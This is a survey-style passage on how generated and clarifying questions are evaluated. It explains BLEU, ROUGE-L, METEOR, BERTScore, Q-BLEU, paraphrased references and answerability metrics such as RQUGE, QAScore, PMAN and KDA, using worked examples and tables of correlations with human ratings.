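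One reason to keep collecting such ratings is that they can help predict which questions a text will go on to answer. Wu and colleagues, working with news articles and talks, found that the questions raters considered salient were more often answered later in the same text, which the raters had not yet read (Spearman correlation 0.65). In the everyday conversations that Decker and colleagues studied, the link was two to three times weaker, perhaps because speakers interrupt each other and change the subject.

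Second, raters agree more when they know what the question is for. For *EduAgentQG* (2025), experts scored generated maths questions from 0 to 10 on how well they fitted a stated teaching objective, with a weighted kappa of 0.72. When they chose between a generated question and a human-written one, kappa was 0.71, about three times what Levy and colleagues found for their choice between two questions. The studies differ in other ways, but a stated objective leaves raters less to guess. However, the ratings then hold only for that objective. Wang and colleagues' ratings had the same limit because raters saw the facet behind each clarifying question.

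Another way to avoid guessing is to ask the actual user. In *Substance over Style* (2025), people who had talked to a coaching system and experts who read the transcripts rated the same 155 conversations, and their agreement was only low to moderate. The ratings covered whole conversations, but there is little reason to expect outsiders to do better on a single question, which gives them less information.

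Shen and colleagues recruited ten people who knew the Adobe product to approximate real users. The raters saw the user's question, the assistant's reply and up to five earlier questions, and judged the suggestions as if they were that user. For usefulness, they preferred the new system's suggestions in 35% of comparisons and the old system's in 28%, and rated the two equally good in 35%. The researchers published separate results for four of the raters and attributed the differences to their jobs, since product staff liked the new system more than engineers did.

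The figures don't support that very well. The engineer who preferred the old system probably made only 32 comparisons, since all of that person's shares are multiples of 1/32, so the old system's lead would be only 16 to 13. The two product raters also disagreed, with one calling the sets equally useful 21% of the time and the other 67%. Jobs may well matter, but separating their effect from individual differences would take several raters from each job, all judging the same conversations.

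## Comparing a generated question with reference questions

The oldest automatic scores are overlap metrics, which count the words a generated question shares with a reference question. Researchers first built them for translations and summaries, where the source text largely determines what a good output must say. Questions are less constrained, because two people who read the same passage or the same vague request may ask about different things, or ask the same thing in different words.

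Suppose a user tells a search assistant "I am looking for information about South Africa", and the reference question is "are you looking for pictures of South Africa". System A asks "are you looking for maps of South Africa", and system B asks "do you want to see photos of the country". B asks the same thing as the reference and A doesn't, so a score that measured meaning would rate B much higher.

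### How four common scores work

BLEU measures how much of the generated question also appears in the reference. It compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one word to four, the evaluator calculates the precision, which is the number of matching n-grams divided by the number of n-grams in the generated question. An n-gram can match only as many times as it appears in the reference, so a question that repeated "South" eight times would get one match if the reference contained the word once.

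| N-gram length | A: maps of South Africa | B: photos of the country |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 7/8 | 2/9 |
| Two words | 5/7 | 0/8 |
| Three words | 3/6 | 0/7 |
| Four words | 1/5 | 0/6 |

BLEU-4 is the fourth root of the product of the four precisions. For A the product is 1/16, so the score is 0.5. For B it is 0, because one zero wipes out the whole product. A very short question could reach perfect precision with a few safe words, so BLEU also has a brevity penalty (BP):

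BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Here p₁ to p_N are the precisions, c is the number of words in the generated question, and r is the number of words in the reference. Neither A nor B is shorter than the reference, so BP is 1 for both. Many papers multiply the result by 100 and would report A's score as 50.

B scores zero partly because it is scored alone. BLEU's designers intended it for large test sets, where the evaluator adds up the matches over all the texts before dividing. Liu, Zhou and Wilson (2021), in *Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics*, warn that BLEU is unreliable on single sentences. Some programs add a small amount to zero counts, so two programs can give the same question different scores.

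ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both questions in the same order, with gaps allowed. For A this is seven words, everything except "maps". For B it is two words, "you … of". Recall is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the reference, which gives 7/8 for A and 2/8 for B. Precision divides by the length of the generated question instead, which gives 7/8 for A and 2/9 for B. With equal weight on both, ROUGE-L is 0.88 for A and 0.24 for B. Some versions weight recall so heavily that precision barely affects the score.

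METEOR also matches words that share a stem, such as "look" and "looking", and words that its dictionary lists as synonyms. It combines precision P and recall R over single words, then lowers the score if the matched words are scattered:

METEOR = (1 − penalty) × P × R / (αP + (1 − α)R)

penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³

A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent in both questions. A has seven matches in two chunks, "are you looking for" and "of South Africa", so the penalty is only 0.01 and the score is 0.86. If the dictionary lists "photos" and "pictures" as synonyms, B has three matches in two chunks, "you" and "photos of". With α at 0.9, a common setting that favours recall, B scores 0.32. The synonym match raises B's score, but it is still far below A's.

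BERTScore compares words by similarity instead of requiring exact matches. A language model called BERT turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence, and words with similar uses get similar vectors. Precision is the average similarity between each word in the generated question and the most similar word in the reference. Recall is the same average for the reference's words, each matched to the most similar word in the generated question, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two. B gets credit for "photos" and perhaps for "country". But people use "maps" in much the same places as "pictures", so A loses little for asking about the wrong thing. If the similarity is 0.8 for "maps" and 1 for A's seven other words, A's precision is 0.975, and B's nine words would need the same average similarity to equal it.

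### Which words matter

A missing "the" can lower a question's BLEU or ROUGE-L score as much as a missing name. *Towards a Better Metric for Evaluating Question Generation Systems* (Nema and Khapra, 2018) compares two hypothetical systems' versions of the question "Who was the director of Titanic?" The first, "director of Titanic?", is clumsy but answerable, and its BLEU-3 score is 36.8. The second, "Who was the director of?", scores 81.9 even though it can't be answered without the film's name.

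These numbers come entirely from the brevity penalty, because every n-gram in both questions also occurs in the reference and all the precisions are therefore 1. The reference has six words. The clumsy question has three, so its penalty is e^(1 − 6/3) = 0.368, and the other has five, so its penalty is e^(1 − 6/5) = 0.819. This calculation ignores question marks. If the program counts the question mark as a word, as many do, the scores become 47.2 and 71.4. The order is the same but the gap shrinks by almost half, which is one reason not to compare BLEU scores from different papers.

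Nema and Khapra altered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets to find out which words matter to people. SQuAD's questions are about Wikipedia passages, WikiMovies' about a film database, and VQA's about images. The researchers removed function words (such as "the" and "of"), up to three names, or other content words, or they changed the question word, for instance from "who" to "what". Two people then rated the answerability of each altered question from 1 (all the important information was missing) to 5 (all of it was there).

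In a first trial, the raters could see the image or document. Shown a picture of a cat drinking milk, they rated "What is the drinking?" as answerable because they could fill in the missing word "cat" from the picture. The researchers therefore hid the source and told raters only whether a question was about a document, a database or an image. They also refined the instructions after a pilot in which raters confused "most" with "all" of the important information. In the main study, agreement between raters (kappa) was between 0.63 and 0.81.

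The researchers scored each damaged question against its original and correlated the scores with the ratings. The table below includes NIST, a variant of BLEU that gives more weight to rarer word sequences.

| Pearson correlation with answerability ratings | SQuAD | VQA | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.167 | −0.025 | 0.179 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.065 | −0.086 | −0.020 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.165 | −0.009 | 0.091 |
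| METEOR | 0.107 | −0.035 | 0.198 |
| NIST | 0.173 | 0.158 | 0.088 |
| Q-BLEU1 | 0.258 | 0.405 | 0.828 |
| Q-BLEU4 | 0.233 | 0.373 | 0.826 |
| One human rater with the other | 0.823 | 0.842 | 0.934 |

On SQuAD, the correlations of the existing metrics range from 0.065 to 0.173, and several could be due to chance. BLEU-4 does worse than BLEU-1 on all three datasets, probably because removing function words breaks up nearly every longer word sequence while leaving the question easy to understand.

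The Q-BLEU rows show Nema and Khapra's own proposal. It sorts words into four groups: named entities, other content words, question words and function words. In each group, it counts the words of the generated question that match the reference, then takes a weighted average of the four precisions and another of the four recalls:

P = Σ wᵢ × (matches in group i / words of group i in the generated question)

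R = Σ wᵢ × (matches in group i / words of group i in the reference)

Answerability = 2PR / (P + R)

Q-BLEU = δ × Answerability + (1 − δ) × BLEU

Nema and Khapra chose the weights w and the share δ that gave the highest correlation with the human ratings. They used 300 rated questions per dataset for this and calculated the correlations in the table on the other 600 to 700. For Q-BLEU1, the tuning gave these values:

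| | Named entities | Other content words | Question words | Function words | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| VQA | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| WikiMovies | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.83 |

Names matter most in questions about films and hardly at all in questions about images, because people ask about things like cats and trucks. With the film weights, and counting an absent group as zero, "director of Titanic?" scores 0.87 for answerability and 0.79 for Q-BLEU1. "Who was the director of?" scores 0.44 and 0.50, so the question that can be answered now ranks higher.

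The large gain on WikiMovies makes sense because film questions usually consist of a name and a relation, and can't be answered without the name. Document questions are less regular. Raters thought that removing "famous" from "What famous person congratulated him?" did almost no harm (0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the shortened question's Q-BLEU was 0.17. When "Tesla" was removed from a question about when he began working for the Continental Edison Company, raters gave it 0.10 but its Q-BLEU was 0.84, presumably because the company's name still matched.

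Nema and Khapra also trained question-answering models on damaged questions, to see whether questions with a higher Q-BLEU make better training data. On WikiMovies, a model trained on questions without function words got 75.6% right, close to the 76.5% for intact questions, while one trained on questions without names got 18%. BLEU-4 wrongly scores the questions without function words lower than those without names (25.4 against 41.9), and Q-BLEU4 correctly scores them higher (84.0 against 48.5). On SQuAD, though, questions without names had the lowest Q-BLEU4 of the four kinds of damaged question but made the best training data. Nema and Khapra describe the general trend as better than BLEU's, which is true but rests mostly on the WikiMovies results.

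Damaged questions can't show how a metric scores the mistakes of real systems. A damaged question is always about the same thing as its original, so the original is always the right standard and every missing word is a real loss. A real system may instead ask a fluent question with a different answer from the intended one, like the question in the previous section about how many men Duquesne sent. The raters also didn't see the source, so their "answerable" meant that the question was complete, not that the passage answers it. A perfectly formed question about something the passage never mentions could get a 5. Nema and Khapra considered using a real system's output, but raters who looked at 200 such questions found them too poor for a systematic study. Systems now rarely leave out a name or a verb.

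Q-BLEU also relies on the assumption that the reference is the only right question. In the South Africa example, A matches the country's name and "looking", while B matches only function words, so A still scores much higher.

### Ratings of real systems' questions

Fu and colleagues tested ten reference-based scores on QGEval, their set of 3,000 rated questions. Besides the scores already described, they included MoverScore, which measures how far the word vectors of one question must move to match those of the other, and BLEURT, a language model trained on human ratings of text. BARTScore and GPTScore use the probability a language model assigns to the generated question given the reference. QSTS compares the type, named entities and meaning of the two questions. The numbers are Pearson correlations with the human ratings, sorted by the correlation with answerability, highest first.

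| | Answerability | Answer consistency | Consistency | Relevance | Fluency | Clarity | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 0.144 | 0.271 | 0.098 | 0.104 | 0.078 | 0.105 | 0.179 |
| METEOR | 0.131 | 0.253 | 0.059 | 0.079 | 0.020 | 0.088 | 0.106 |
| BERTScore | 0.131 | 0.231 | 0.091 | 0.113 | 0.140 | 0.123 | 0.313 |
| QSTS | 0.130 | 0.250 | 0.043 | 0.077 | 0.016 | 0.104 | 0.015 |
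| ROUGE-L | 0.127 | 0.233 | 0.079 | 0.085 | 0.080 | 0.086 | 0.234 |
| Q-BLEU4 | 0.113 | 0.198 | 0.075 | 0.058 | 0.072 | 0.082 | 0.216 |
| GPTScore (with reference) | 0.106 | 0.187 | 0.054 | 0.006 | 0.069 | 0.086 | 0.182 |
| MoverScore | 0.101 | 0.188 | 0.058 | 0.071 | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.209 |
| BARTScore (with reference) | 0.092 | 0.190 | 0.078 | 0.109 | 0.087 | 0.079 | 0.235 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.080 | 0.162 | 0.032 | 0.041 | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.138 |

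BLEURT has the highest correlation with answerability, 0.144, so it accounts for about 2% of the variation in the ratings. Q-BLEU4's correlation is 0.113, a little above BLEU-4's 0.080, so the improvement that Nema and Khapra found on damaged questions mostly disappears on real ones.

The ceiling effect in the ratings explains some of this weakness. But the effect is mildest for answer consistency, where the best reference-based score still reaches only 0.271. In the same study, a score based on trying to answer the question, rather than comparing it with a reference, reached 0.561. Both scores are compared with the same ratings, so the ceiling can't explain a gap that large.

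BLEU-4 agreed even less with human ratings when Fu and colleagues averaged it over each system's questions, although averaging often makes a noisy score more reliable. T5-large, a model fine-tuned on questions from the same datasets, had the highest mean BLEU-4 of any system, at 0.177. GPT-4 scored 0.078 with examples in its prompt and 0.067 without, the lowest score of all. Yet people gave these two GPT-4 set-ups the highest average ratings across the seven criteria, level with the human-written references. A developer who chose by BLEU-4 would have rejected the system that people rated highest. Fine-tuned models learn the habits of the people who wrote the dataset, and matching those habits raises BLEU whether or not it makes a question better.

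### One reference, many good questions

Nguyen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Reference-based Metrics Disprove Themselves in Question Generation*, tested the metrics without relying on ratings. Following the procedure used to build the datasets, annotators read the same passages, saw the same intended answers and wrote new questions. The researchers then scored these questions against the originals. They argued that if the metrics work, a second good human question should score no worse than a machine's. The annotators also wrote another version after seeing which words of the passage the original question had used.

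| SQuAD questions, scored against the originals | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human questions | 12.78 | 37.83 | 91.52 |
| New human questions, using the original's words | 27.43 | 53.62 | 93.85 |
| BART-base, fine-tuned on SQuAD | 19.53 | 44.79 | 92.13 |
| GPT-3.5, with examples in the prompt | 18.06 | 43.58 | 92.18 |

Human-written questions score below both models unless the annotators know the words of the original question, which more than doubles their BLEU-4. BERTScore has the same fault, but it is harder to see because all its values fall within a few points of each other.

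Metrics that compare a question with a reference can score text that isn't a question above a question written by a person. Nguyen and colleagues showed this on HotpotQA, whose questions combine two passages, by having GPT-3.5 write statements that reuse the original question's words but ask nothing. The average ROUGE-L was 0.40 for these statements, 0.34 for the new human questions, 0.26 for simpler questions that needed only one passage, and 0.10 for random questions. BLEU, BLEURT, BERTScore and Q-BLEU also gave the statements the highest average. This is stronger evidence against the metrics than a machine's question outscoring a person's, because the machine's question may really be better, as people's ratings of GPT-4 suggest.

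BART-base sometimes produced statements instead of questions when asked for HotpotQA questions. Its BLEU-4 score was 14.57, almost the same as the 14.80 for the new human questions, but people rated its output 2.80 for naturalness, answerability and complexity combined, compared with 5.45 for the human questions.

All these annotators were writing questions for a fixed answer, but clarifying questions and suggested questions don't have one. A person who wants information about South Africa may want pictures, a map or population figures, and a good assistant could ask about any of them. Question A, about maps, is wrong only if the evaluator already knows that this user wants pictures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their references each concern one facet, so a good question about another facet can get a low score. Suggested questions have even more valid alternatives. With a single reference,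 the score then measures how closely the generated question matches the one that one person happened to ask.

### Adding more references

The obvious remedy is to compare each generated question with several references and keep the best score. Few datasets have more than one reference per question, so in *Evaluation of Question Generation Needs More References*, Oh, Go and colleagues (2023) had language models write up to 20 paraphrases of each reference. They tested this on quiz questions that people had accepted or rejected. The references were also generated questions that people had accepted, which makes this a slightly easier test than one with human-written references.

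| Pearson correlation with human acceptance | One reference | With ChatGPT's paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.203 | 0.363 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.291 | 0.380 |
| METEOR | 0.345 | 0.412 |
| BERTScore | 0.356 | 0.403 |
| MoverScore | 0.438 | 0.495 |
| BLEURT | 0.474 | 0.502 |

BLEU-4 gains most because it is the least tolerant of different wording. In one case, a system wrote "What is the definition of sustainable energy?" and the reference was "What does it mean if energy is sustainable?" BLEU-4 was 0. The score rose to 1 when the paraphrases were included, because one of them was identical to the system's question.

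In the South Africa example, adding the paraphrase "do you want to see photos of South Africa" would raise B's BLEU-4 score from 0 to 0.73. A's score would stay at 0.5, so B would score higher.

The gains level off at about five paraphrases, so there is little reason to use 20. The quality of the paraphrases matters more than their number. In a check of 50 pairs for each model, raters found that 93% of ChatGPT's paraphrases kept the meaning, compared with 79% for GPT-3 without examples. Paraphrases from an older, specially trained model lowered the correlations of METEOR, MoverScore and BLEURT. With more references, bad questions are also more likely to match one. BLEU-4 rose by 0.227 on average for accepted questions and only 0.035 for rejected ones, but METEOR rose almost equally for both, by 0.103 and 0.094.

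Nguyen and colleagues tried a similar method on their HotpotQA ratings and found less improvement. The correlation with answerability rose from 0.16 to 0.18 for BLEU-4 and from 0.27 to 0.33 for BERTScore, and Q-BLEU didn't improve.

Neither study helps with the deeper problem, because a paraphrase asks the same question as the reference. Oh and colleagues say their method doesn't suit systems that may choose what to ask about. If the reference asks about pictures, adding paraphrases of it won't give credit to a good question about the population. To credit such questions, an evaluator would need several people to write their own questions for each request or conversation. It may then be cheaper to have those people rate the systems' questions directly.

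### Removing stock openings

Many clarifying questions also begin with the same few words. Wang and colleagues built a system that starts every question with one of eight stock openings, such as "would you like to" or "are you looking for", and uses the language model GPT-2 to generate the rest. If the reference begins the same way, the system gets credit for words it did not have to generate.

In one example, the reference question is "would you like to see some pictures of South Africa". The weaker candidate, "would you like to take pictures of", shares six of its seven words with the reference, while the better candidate, "are you looking for pictures of South Africa", shares five of eight. Without the opening phrases "would you like to" and "are you looking for", the weaker candidate shares two of its three words and the better one shares all four.

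Wang and colleagues therefore scored every system twice, with and without the openings. The effect was largest for a system that had an opening but no information about the facet. Its BLEU-4 fell from 9.96 to 3.21, so about two thirds of its score had come from the opening. Five annotators per question rated the usefulness of four other systems, which allows a comparison:

| System | Rated "Good" for usefulness | BLEU-4, whole question | BLEU-4, no opening | METEOR, whole question | METEOR, no opening |
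|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on requests and facets | 11.5% | 12.10 | 6.72 | 31.71 | 20.14 |
| The same, with an instruction to use the facet's words | 29.4% | 15.39 | 11.18 | 40.81 | 32.99 |
| Stock opening followed by the facet | 50.8% | 17.61 | 9.47 | 46.02 | 38.58 |
| Wang and colleagues' system | 68.9% | 18.88 | 18.99 | 44.19 | 43.79 |

METEOR ranks the four systems in the same order as the annotators once the openings are removed. On whole questions, it gives the highest score to the system that just adds the facet to an opening, although that system can produce questions like "Are you interested in online" for someone who asked about poker tournaments.

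For BLEU-4, by contrast, removing the openings makes the ranking worse. The scores for whole questions already follow the annotators' order, and without the openings the two middle systems swap places. Removing the openings does show the gap between the top two systems better. The annotators saw a clear difference between them, while their whole-question scores of 17.61 and 18.88 look like a near tie. But the method doesn't reliably improve the ranking, and four systems are too few to say when it will.

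The human labels are not fully independent of the references either, because the annotators could see the references while rating and may have favoured questions that resembled them. They also rated only one version of Wang and colleagues' system. Another version, which picks among the eight candidate questions by their word overlap with the user's request, had a higher BLEU-4 than the rated version on whole questions (21.61) but a lower one without the openings (17.42). The researchers chose their final version by the scores without openings, and without ratings of the other version we can't tell whether people would have agreed.

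### What overlap scores can still do

The strongest evidence for using an overlap metric comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared metrics for conversational search and judged METEOR the best overall. They examined whether each metric reliably distinguishes between systems, agrees with people's preferences, and tracks qualities such as adequacy and fluency. On MSDialog, a collection of conversations from a Microsoft support forum, METEOR scores differed significantly for 65.6% of the pairs of systems, the highest share of any metric they tested.

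METEOR's agreement with people was much weaker. Of two answers from the same conversation, it gave the higher score to the one with more "helpful" votes 55.65% of the time, compared with 50.02% for picking at random. On a second dataset, Wizard of Wikipedia, METEOR reached 93.98%, but the researchers caution against reading much into this. The preferred sentence was the one a person had chosen to base their reply on, so it naturally shared many words with that reply.

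All these tests evaluated answers, not questions, and METEOR's correlation with answerability in QGEval is only 0.131. A metric can also find reliable differences between systems and still be wrong, as BLEU-4 does when it very consistently ranks GPT-4 and the fine-tuned models in the wrong order.

Overlap scores still take little compute, give repeatable results and can detect gross failures. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, all five reference-based scores put random questions far below the rest, so a sudden drop after a software update is worth investigating. Evaluators can also use overlap scores without a reference, to flag suggestions that repeat the wording of the user's request or of each other. The scores are less suitable for comparing a fine-tuned model with a prompted one, or for deciding whether to show a particular question.

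Researchers have known about these weaknesses for years but still use the scores. Fu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that reference-based scores still dominated the automatic evaluation of question generation. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic metrics, cites Nema and Khapra on question generation and adds that in summarisation the versions of ROUGE give more conflicting results on highly rated texts, so they are least useful when systems are good. In translation, according to *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), BLEU is still widely used even though a shared task in 2022 found that overlap metrics correlate poorly with human ratings and recommended moving away from them.

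Some newer work on clarifying questions keeps the references but compares something other than wording. *A Small Model Asks Better*, from October 2026, rejects both BLEU and BERTScore because neither shows whether a question offers the user the right options. Its precision is the share of the offered options that are correct, and its recall is the share of the reference's options that the question covers. If the reference for "Tell me about defender" lists the personality type, the television series, the vehicle and the video game, a system that offers the series, the vehicle and a river has a precision of 2/3, a recall of 2/4 and a combined score (F1) of 0.57, however it phrases the question. This scoring requires recognising that "the TV show" and "the television series" are the same option, and the researchers use a language model to do so.

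## Testing answerability by trying to answer the question

A system that writes questions from a document usually starts with a passage and a short answer from it, and must write a question that leads to that answer. To test whether the question is answerable, an evaluator gives it and the passage to a question-answering model, then compares the model's answer with the intended one.

Ji, Lyu and colleagues (2022) point out in *QAScore* that "What is the capital of Ireland?" and "Which city in the Leinster province has the largest population?" would both be good questions for a passage about Ireland when the intended answer is "Dublin". The two questions share few words, but both can pass an answering test.

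*AnswerQuest* (Roemmele, Sidhpura and colleagues, 2021) used a simple form of the test to compare three versions of a question generator. A model answered each question, and its answer was scored by the words it shared with the intended answer, using F1, which combines precision and recall. The three versions scored 0.354, 0.503 and 0.551, and people who rated how clearly the questions were worded ranked them in the same order. Human-written questions scored only 0.718. The answering model makes mistakes, but the questions are also inexact, since people who looked for the answers themselves picked the intended one for only 79% of the human-written questions. A score from an answering test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how human-written questions score with the same model.

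### RQUGE and QAScore

Counting shared words is a crude way to compare two answers. Mohammadshahi, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *RQUGE*, use a second model for the comparison:

a′ = QA(q, D)

score = S(q, a′, a, D)

Here q is the generated question, D is the passage and a is the intended answer. The answering model QA, trained on 20 question-answering datasets, returns an answer a′. The scorer S takes the question, both answers and the passage and returns a score from 1 to 5. It was trained on human ratings of answers, so it can give credit for a correct answer that is worded differently from the intended one.

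Three people rated 600 questions generated by two systems, one much weaker than the other. RQUGE's Pearson correlation with their answerability ratings averaged 0.604 over three datasets, compared with 0.366 for the best of twelve other scores. It ranged from 0.781 on questions that people had typed into Google to 0.400 on MS-MARCO, which has longer answers and was not in the answering model's training data. RQUGE's average Spearman correlation was lower, at 0.436, which suggests that it is better at finding clearly bad questions than at ranking the rest.

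These raters used "answerability" in an unusual sense. They gave a question the top mark only if it contained all the important information and was consistent with the given answer. RQUGE measures something close to the second condition, so the correlation would probably have been lower if the raters had judged only whether the passage answers the question.

QAScore doesn't produce an answer at all. Ji and colleagues show a language model called RoBERTa the passage, the question and the intended answer with one word hidden. RoBERTa estimates how likely each word in its vocabulary is to fill the gap. The evaluator repeats this for every word in the answer and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the correct words:

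QAScore = Σ log P(w | passage, question, answer without w), over all words w in the answer

If the answer is "Dublin" and RoBERTa gives that word a probability of 0.9 with one question and 0.2 with another, the scores are −0.11 and −1.61, so the first question leads to the answer more clearly. Each extra word lowers the score. A two-word answer with a probability of 0.9 for each word scores −0.21, so it is safest to compare scores only between questions written for the same answers. Some words in longer answers may also be easy to predict from the words before them. If an answer includes "American Expeditionary Force", RoBERTa can probably fill in "Force" from the previous two words, whatever the question was.

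Averaged over each system's questions, QAScore had a Pearson correlation of 0.864 with the human scores of eleven systems, and METEOR, the best overlap metric, had 0.801. But the eleventh "system" was the set of human-written questions, which METEOR cannot score because it uses them as references. On the other ten systems, QAScore's correlation is 0.84, too close to METEOR's to tell from ten data points which metric is better. These correlations compare whole systems, so they don't show that QAScore can filter single questions.

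### PMAN

A large language model can both answer the question and compare the answers. Wang, Funakoshi and Okumura (2023) call their version of this method PMAN in *Automatic Answerability Evaluation for Question Generation*. They give the model the passage, the generated question and the intended answer, and prompt it to answer the question itself, compare its answer with the intended one, and then respond "YES" if the intended answer is correct or "NO" if it isn't. The PMAN score is the percentage of questions that get a "YES".

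The researchers first checked these verdicts on 400 questions, half of them yes-or-no questions. For the handmade sets, they kept real questions from HotpotQA as the answerable ones, and made unanswerable ones by pairing a passage with a question and answer from a different, randomly chosen passage. The other sets contain questions by four systems, which the researchers labelled themselves. GPT-4 gave these verdicts:

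| | Answerable questions accepted | Unanswerable questions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Handmade, open questions | 44 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Handmade, yes-or-no questions | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| By systems, open questions | 47 of 48 | 41 of 52 |
| By systems, yes-or-no questions | 57 of 59 | 31 of 41 |

Questions about a completely different topic are easy to reject, but the bad questions that systems generate are harder. GPT-4 accepted 21 of the 93 bad questions and rejected only 3 of the 107 good ones. PMAN therefore tends to overrate systems, especially those that generate many bad questions.

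Yes-or-no questions are harder to test because a guess is right half the time. GPT-3.5, with the same prompt, accepted 23 of the 50 unanswerable ones in the handmade set. Llama 2 gave a usable response to only 48 of the 100 handmade yes-or-no questions, even after several attempts.

The researchers then compared four systems on questions that combine facts from two texts, using 100 questions from each for PMAN and for their own judgement of answerability:

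| System | BLEU-4 | ROUGE | METEOR | PMAN | Answerable according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQG (2020) | 15.2 | 35.3 | 20.5 | 42 | 40 |
| SQG (2020) | 15.4 | 36.9 | 20.3 | 41 | 33 |
| CQG (2022) | 24.8 | 46.0 | 25.1 | 76 | 69 |
| GPT-4 with a short prompt | 14.3 | 35.1 | 21.9 | 97 | 97 |

BLEU and ROUGE rank the GPT-4 system last, but people found 97 of its 100 questions answerable, far more than for any other system. Fu and colleagues found the same fault in BLEU-4 when they compared GPT-4 with fine-tuned models. METEOR ranks the GPT-4 system second.

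The reported perfect rank agreement between PMAN and people is based on only four systems. PMAN separates EQG from SQG by one question in 100, so changing two verdicts could have reversed their order. The other gaps are so wide that almost any sensible test of answerability would have found them. GPT-4 also judged its own questions, though in this case its total matched the human total.

### Asking the question without the source

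A correct answer shows that the passage was useful only if the model could not have answered without it. Moon, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Knowledge Dependency of Questions*, studied this for multiple-choice questions in schools, where each question should test whether a pupil knows a particular fact. Their measure, knowledge-dependent answerability (KDA), requires asking every question twice, once without the fact and once with it:

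KDA = (solvers who are wrong without the fact and right with it) / (solvers who are wrong without the fact)

If six of ten pupils get a question wrong, and five of those six get it right after reading the fact, KDA is 5/6, or 0.83.

KDA excludes pupils who answer correctly before reading the fact. One question in the study asks where coyoteite can be found, and the options are rocks, scissors, spoons and pens. If eight of ten pupils guess "rocks" and the other two choose it after reading the fact, KDA is 1, its maximum, although most pupils never needed the fact. Moon and colleagues list such easy questions as a limitation. KDA measures whether the fact is enough to answer the question. An evaluator also has to look at the share of pupils who were right without the fact to find out whether it is needed.

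To avoid recruiting pupils every time, the researchers replaced them with 18 language models of different sizes. One version of the score counts right and wrong answers as above. The other uses the models' probabilities:

KDA (continuous) = Σ P(wrong without the fact) × P(right with the fact) / Σ P(wrong without the fact)

The sums are over the models. The continuous version still works when every model answers correctly without the fact, a case that would otherwise cause division by zero.

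The researchers also had 116 people answer 480 questions. The models' KDA had a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with the human KDA for the counting version and 0.74 for the continuous one, while BLEU reached 0.26. But the questions come from three datasets, and within each the picture is different:

| Correlation with human KDA | OpenBookQA | TabMCQ | SciQ | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDA, counting version | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
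| KDA, continuous version | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

When shown the fact, people correctly answered 99% of the TabMCQ questions and 96% of the SciQ questions, but only 71% of the OpenBookQA questions. The human scores for TabMCQ and SciQ therefore hardly vary, so the models have little to predict. Much of the high overall correlation probably comes from the difference between OpenBookQA and the two easier datasets, which would not appear in a test on a single dataset.

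Science teachers also judged 96 of the questions. Of those with a continuous KDA above 0.8, they accepted 82% for use in class, but they agreed poorly with each other (kappa 0.20). KDA can also miss serious faults. For example, a question might ask which of water, orange juice, a desk and air is liquid at 20 °C, when the fact says that water is. Solvers who have read the fact choose water, so the score doesn't reflect that orange juice is also correct.

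*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes a stricter way to test whether a piece of text is needed. The study took solvable language puzzles and deleted one example from each, which made the puzzle unsolvable. An evaluator could similarly remove the sentence that contains the answer from a document and check whether the model stops giving that answer.

### Agreement with the QGEval ratings

Fu and colleagues also tested five reference-free metrics on QGEval. These are the Pearson correlations with the human ratings:

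| | Answerability | Answer consistency | Consistency | Relevance | Fluency | Clarity | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQUGE | 0.211 | 0.561 | 0.200 | 0.070 | 0.045 | 0.092 | 0.126 |
| UniEval | 0.207 | 0.356 | 0.156 | 0.153 | 0.370 | 0.219 | 0.259 |
| GPTScore (with passage) | 0.148 | 0.236 | 0.197 | 0.416 | 0.134 | 0.104 | −0.052 |
| BARTScore (with passage) | 0.018 | −0.015 | −0.001 | 0.053 | −0.148 | −0.035 | −0.511 |
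| QRelScore | −0.026 | −0.025 | 0.002 | 0.032 | −0.213 | −0.096 | −0.553 |

Only RQUGE tries to answer the question. UniEval is a language model that gives a separate score for each criterion. GPTScore and BARTScore work as they do with references, but use the passage instead of a reference.

QRelScore, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *QRelScore*, measures how closely a question relates to its passage. It is the harmonic mean of two parts. The first matches each word of the question to the most closely related word in the passage, using BERT. The second measures how much easier the passage is to predict after reading the question:

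G = (C with question − C without question) / |C without question|, or 0 if this is negative

C is the logarithm of the probability that the language model GPT-2 assigns to the passage. If putting the question before the passage raises C from −40 to −30, G is 0.25. The word-matching part can give a high score to a question the passage doesn't answer. In the researchers' example, Jack drives his car to the bazaar to buy milk and honey. "Where did Jack buy his milk and honey?" scores 0.905, and "Where did Jack buy his car?" still scores 0.816. The second part is meant to correct such cases.

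QRelScore's correlation with answerability was 0.513 in its designers' own test but −0.026 in QGEval. The questions in the designers' test came from two earlier systems, and some probably had little to do with the passage. Nearly every question in QGEval is relevant, so a relevance score can barely distinguish between them. The strong negative correlation with conciseness suggests that QRelScore gives higher scores to questions that copy long stretches of the passage.

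RQUGE's correlation with answerability also fell, from 0.604 in its designers' test to 0.211, barely above UniEval's. But it did better than every other metric in the study on answer consistency. In a newer comparison on the same ratings, *ErrEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that RQUGE still beat several model judges on answer consistency, but the best of those judges reached 0.46 on answerability, more than twice RQUGE's figure.

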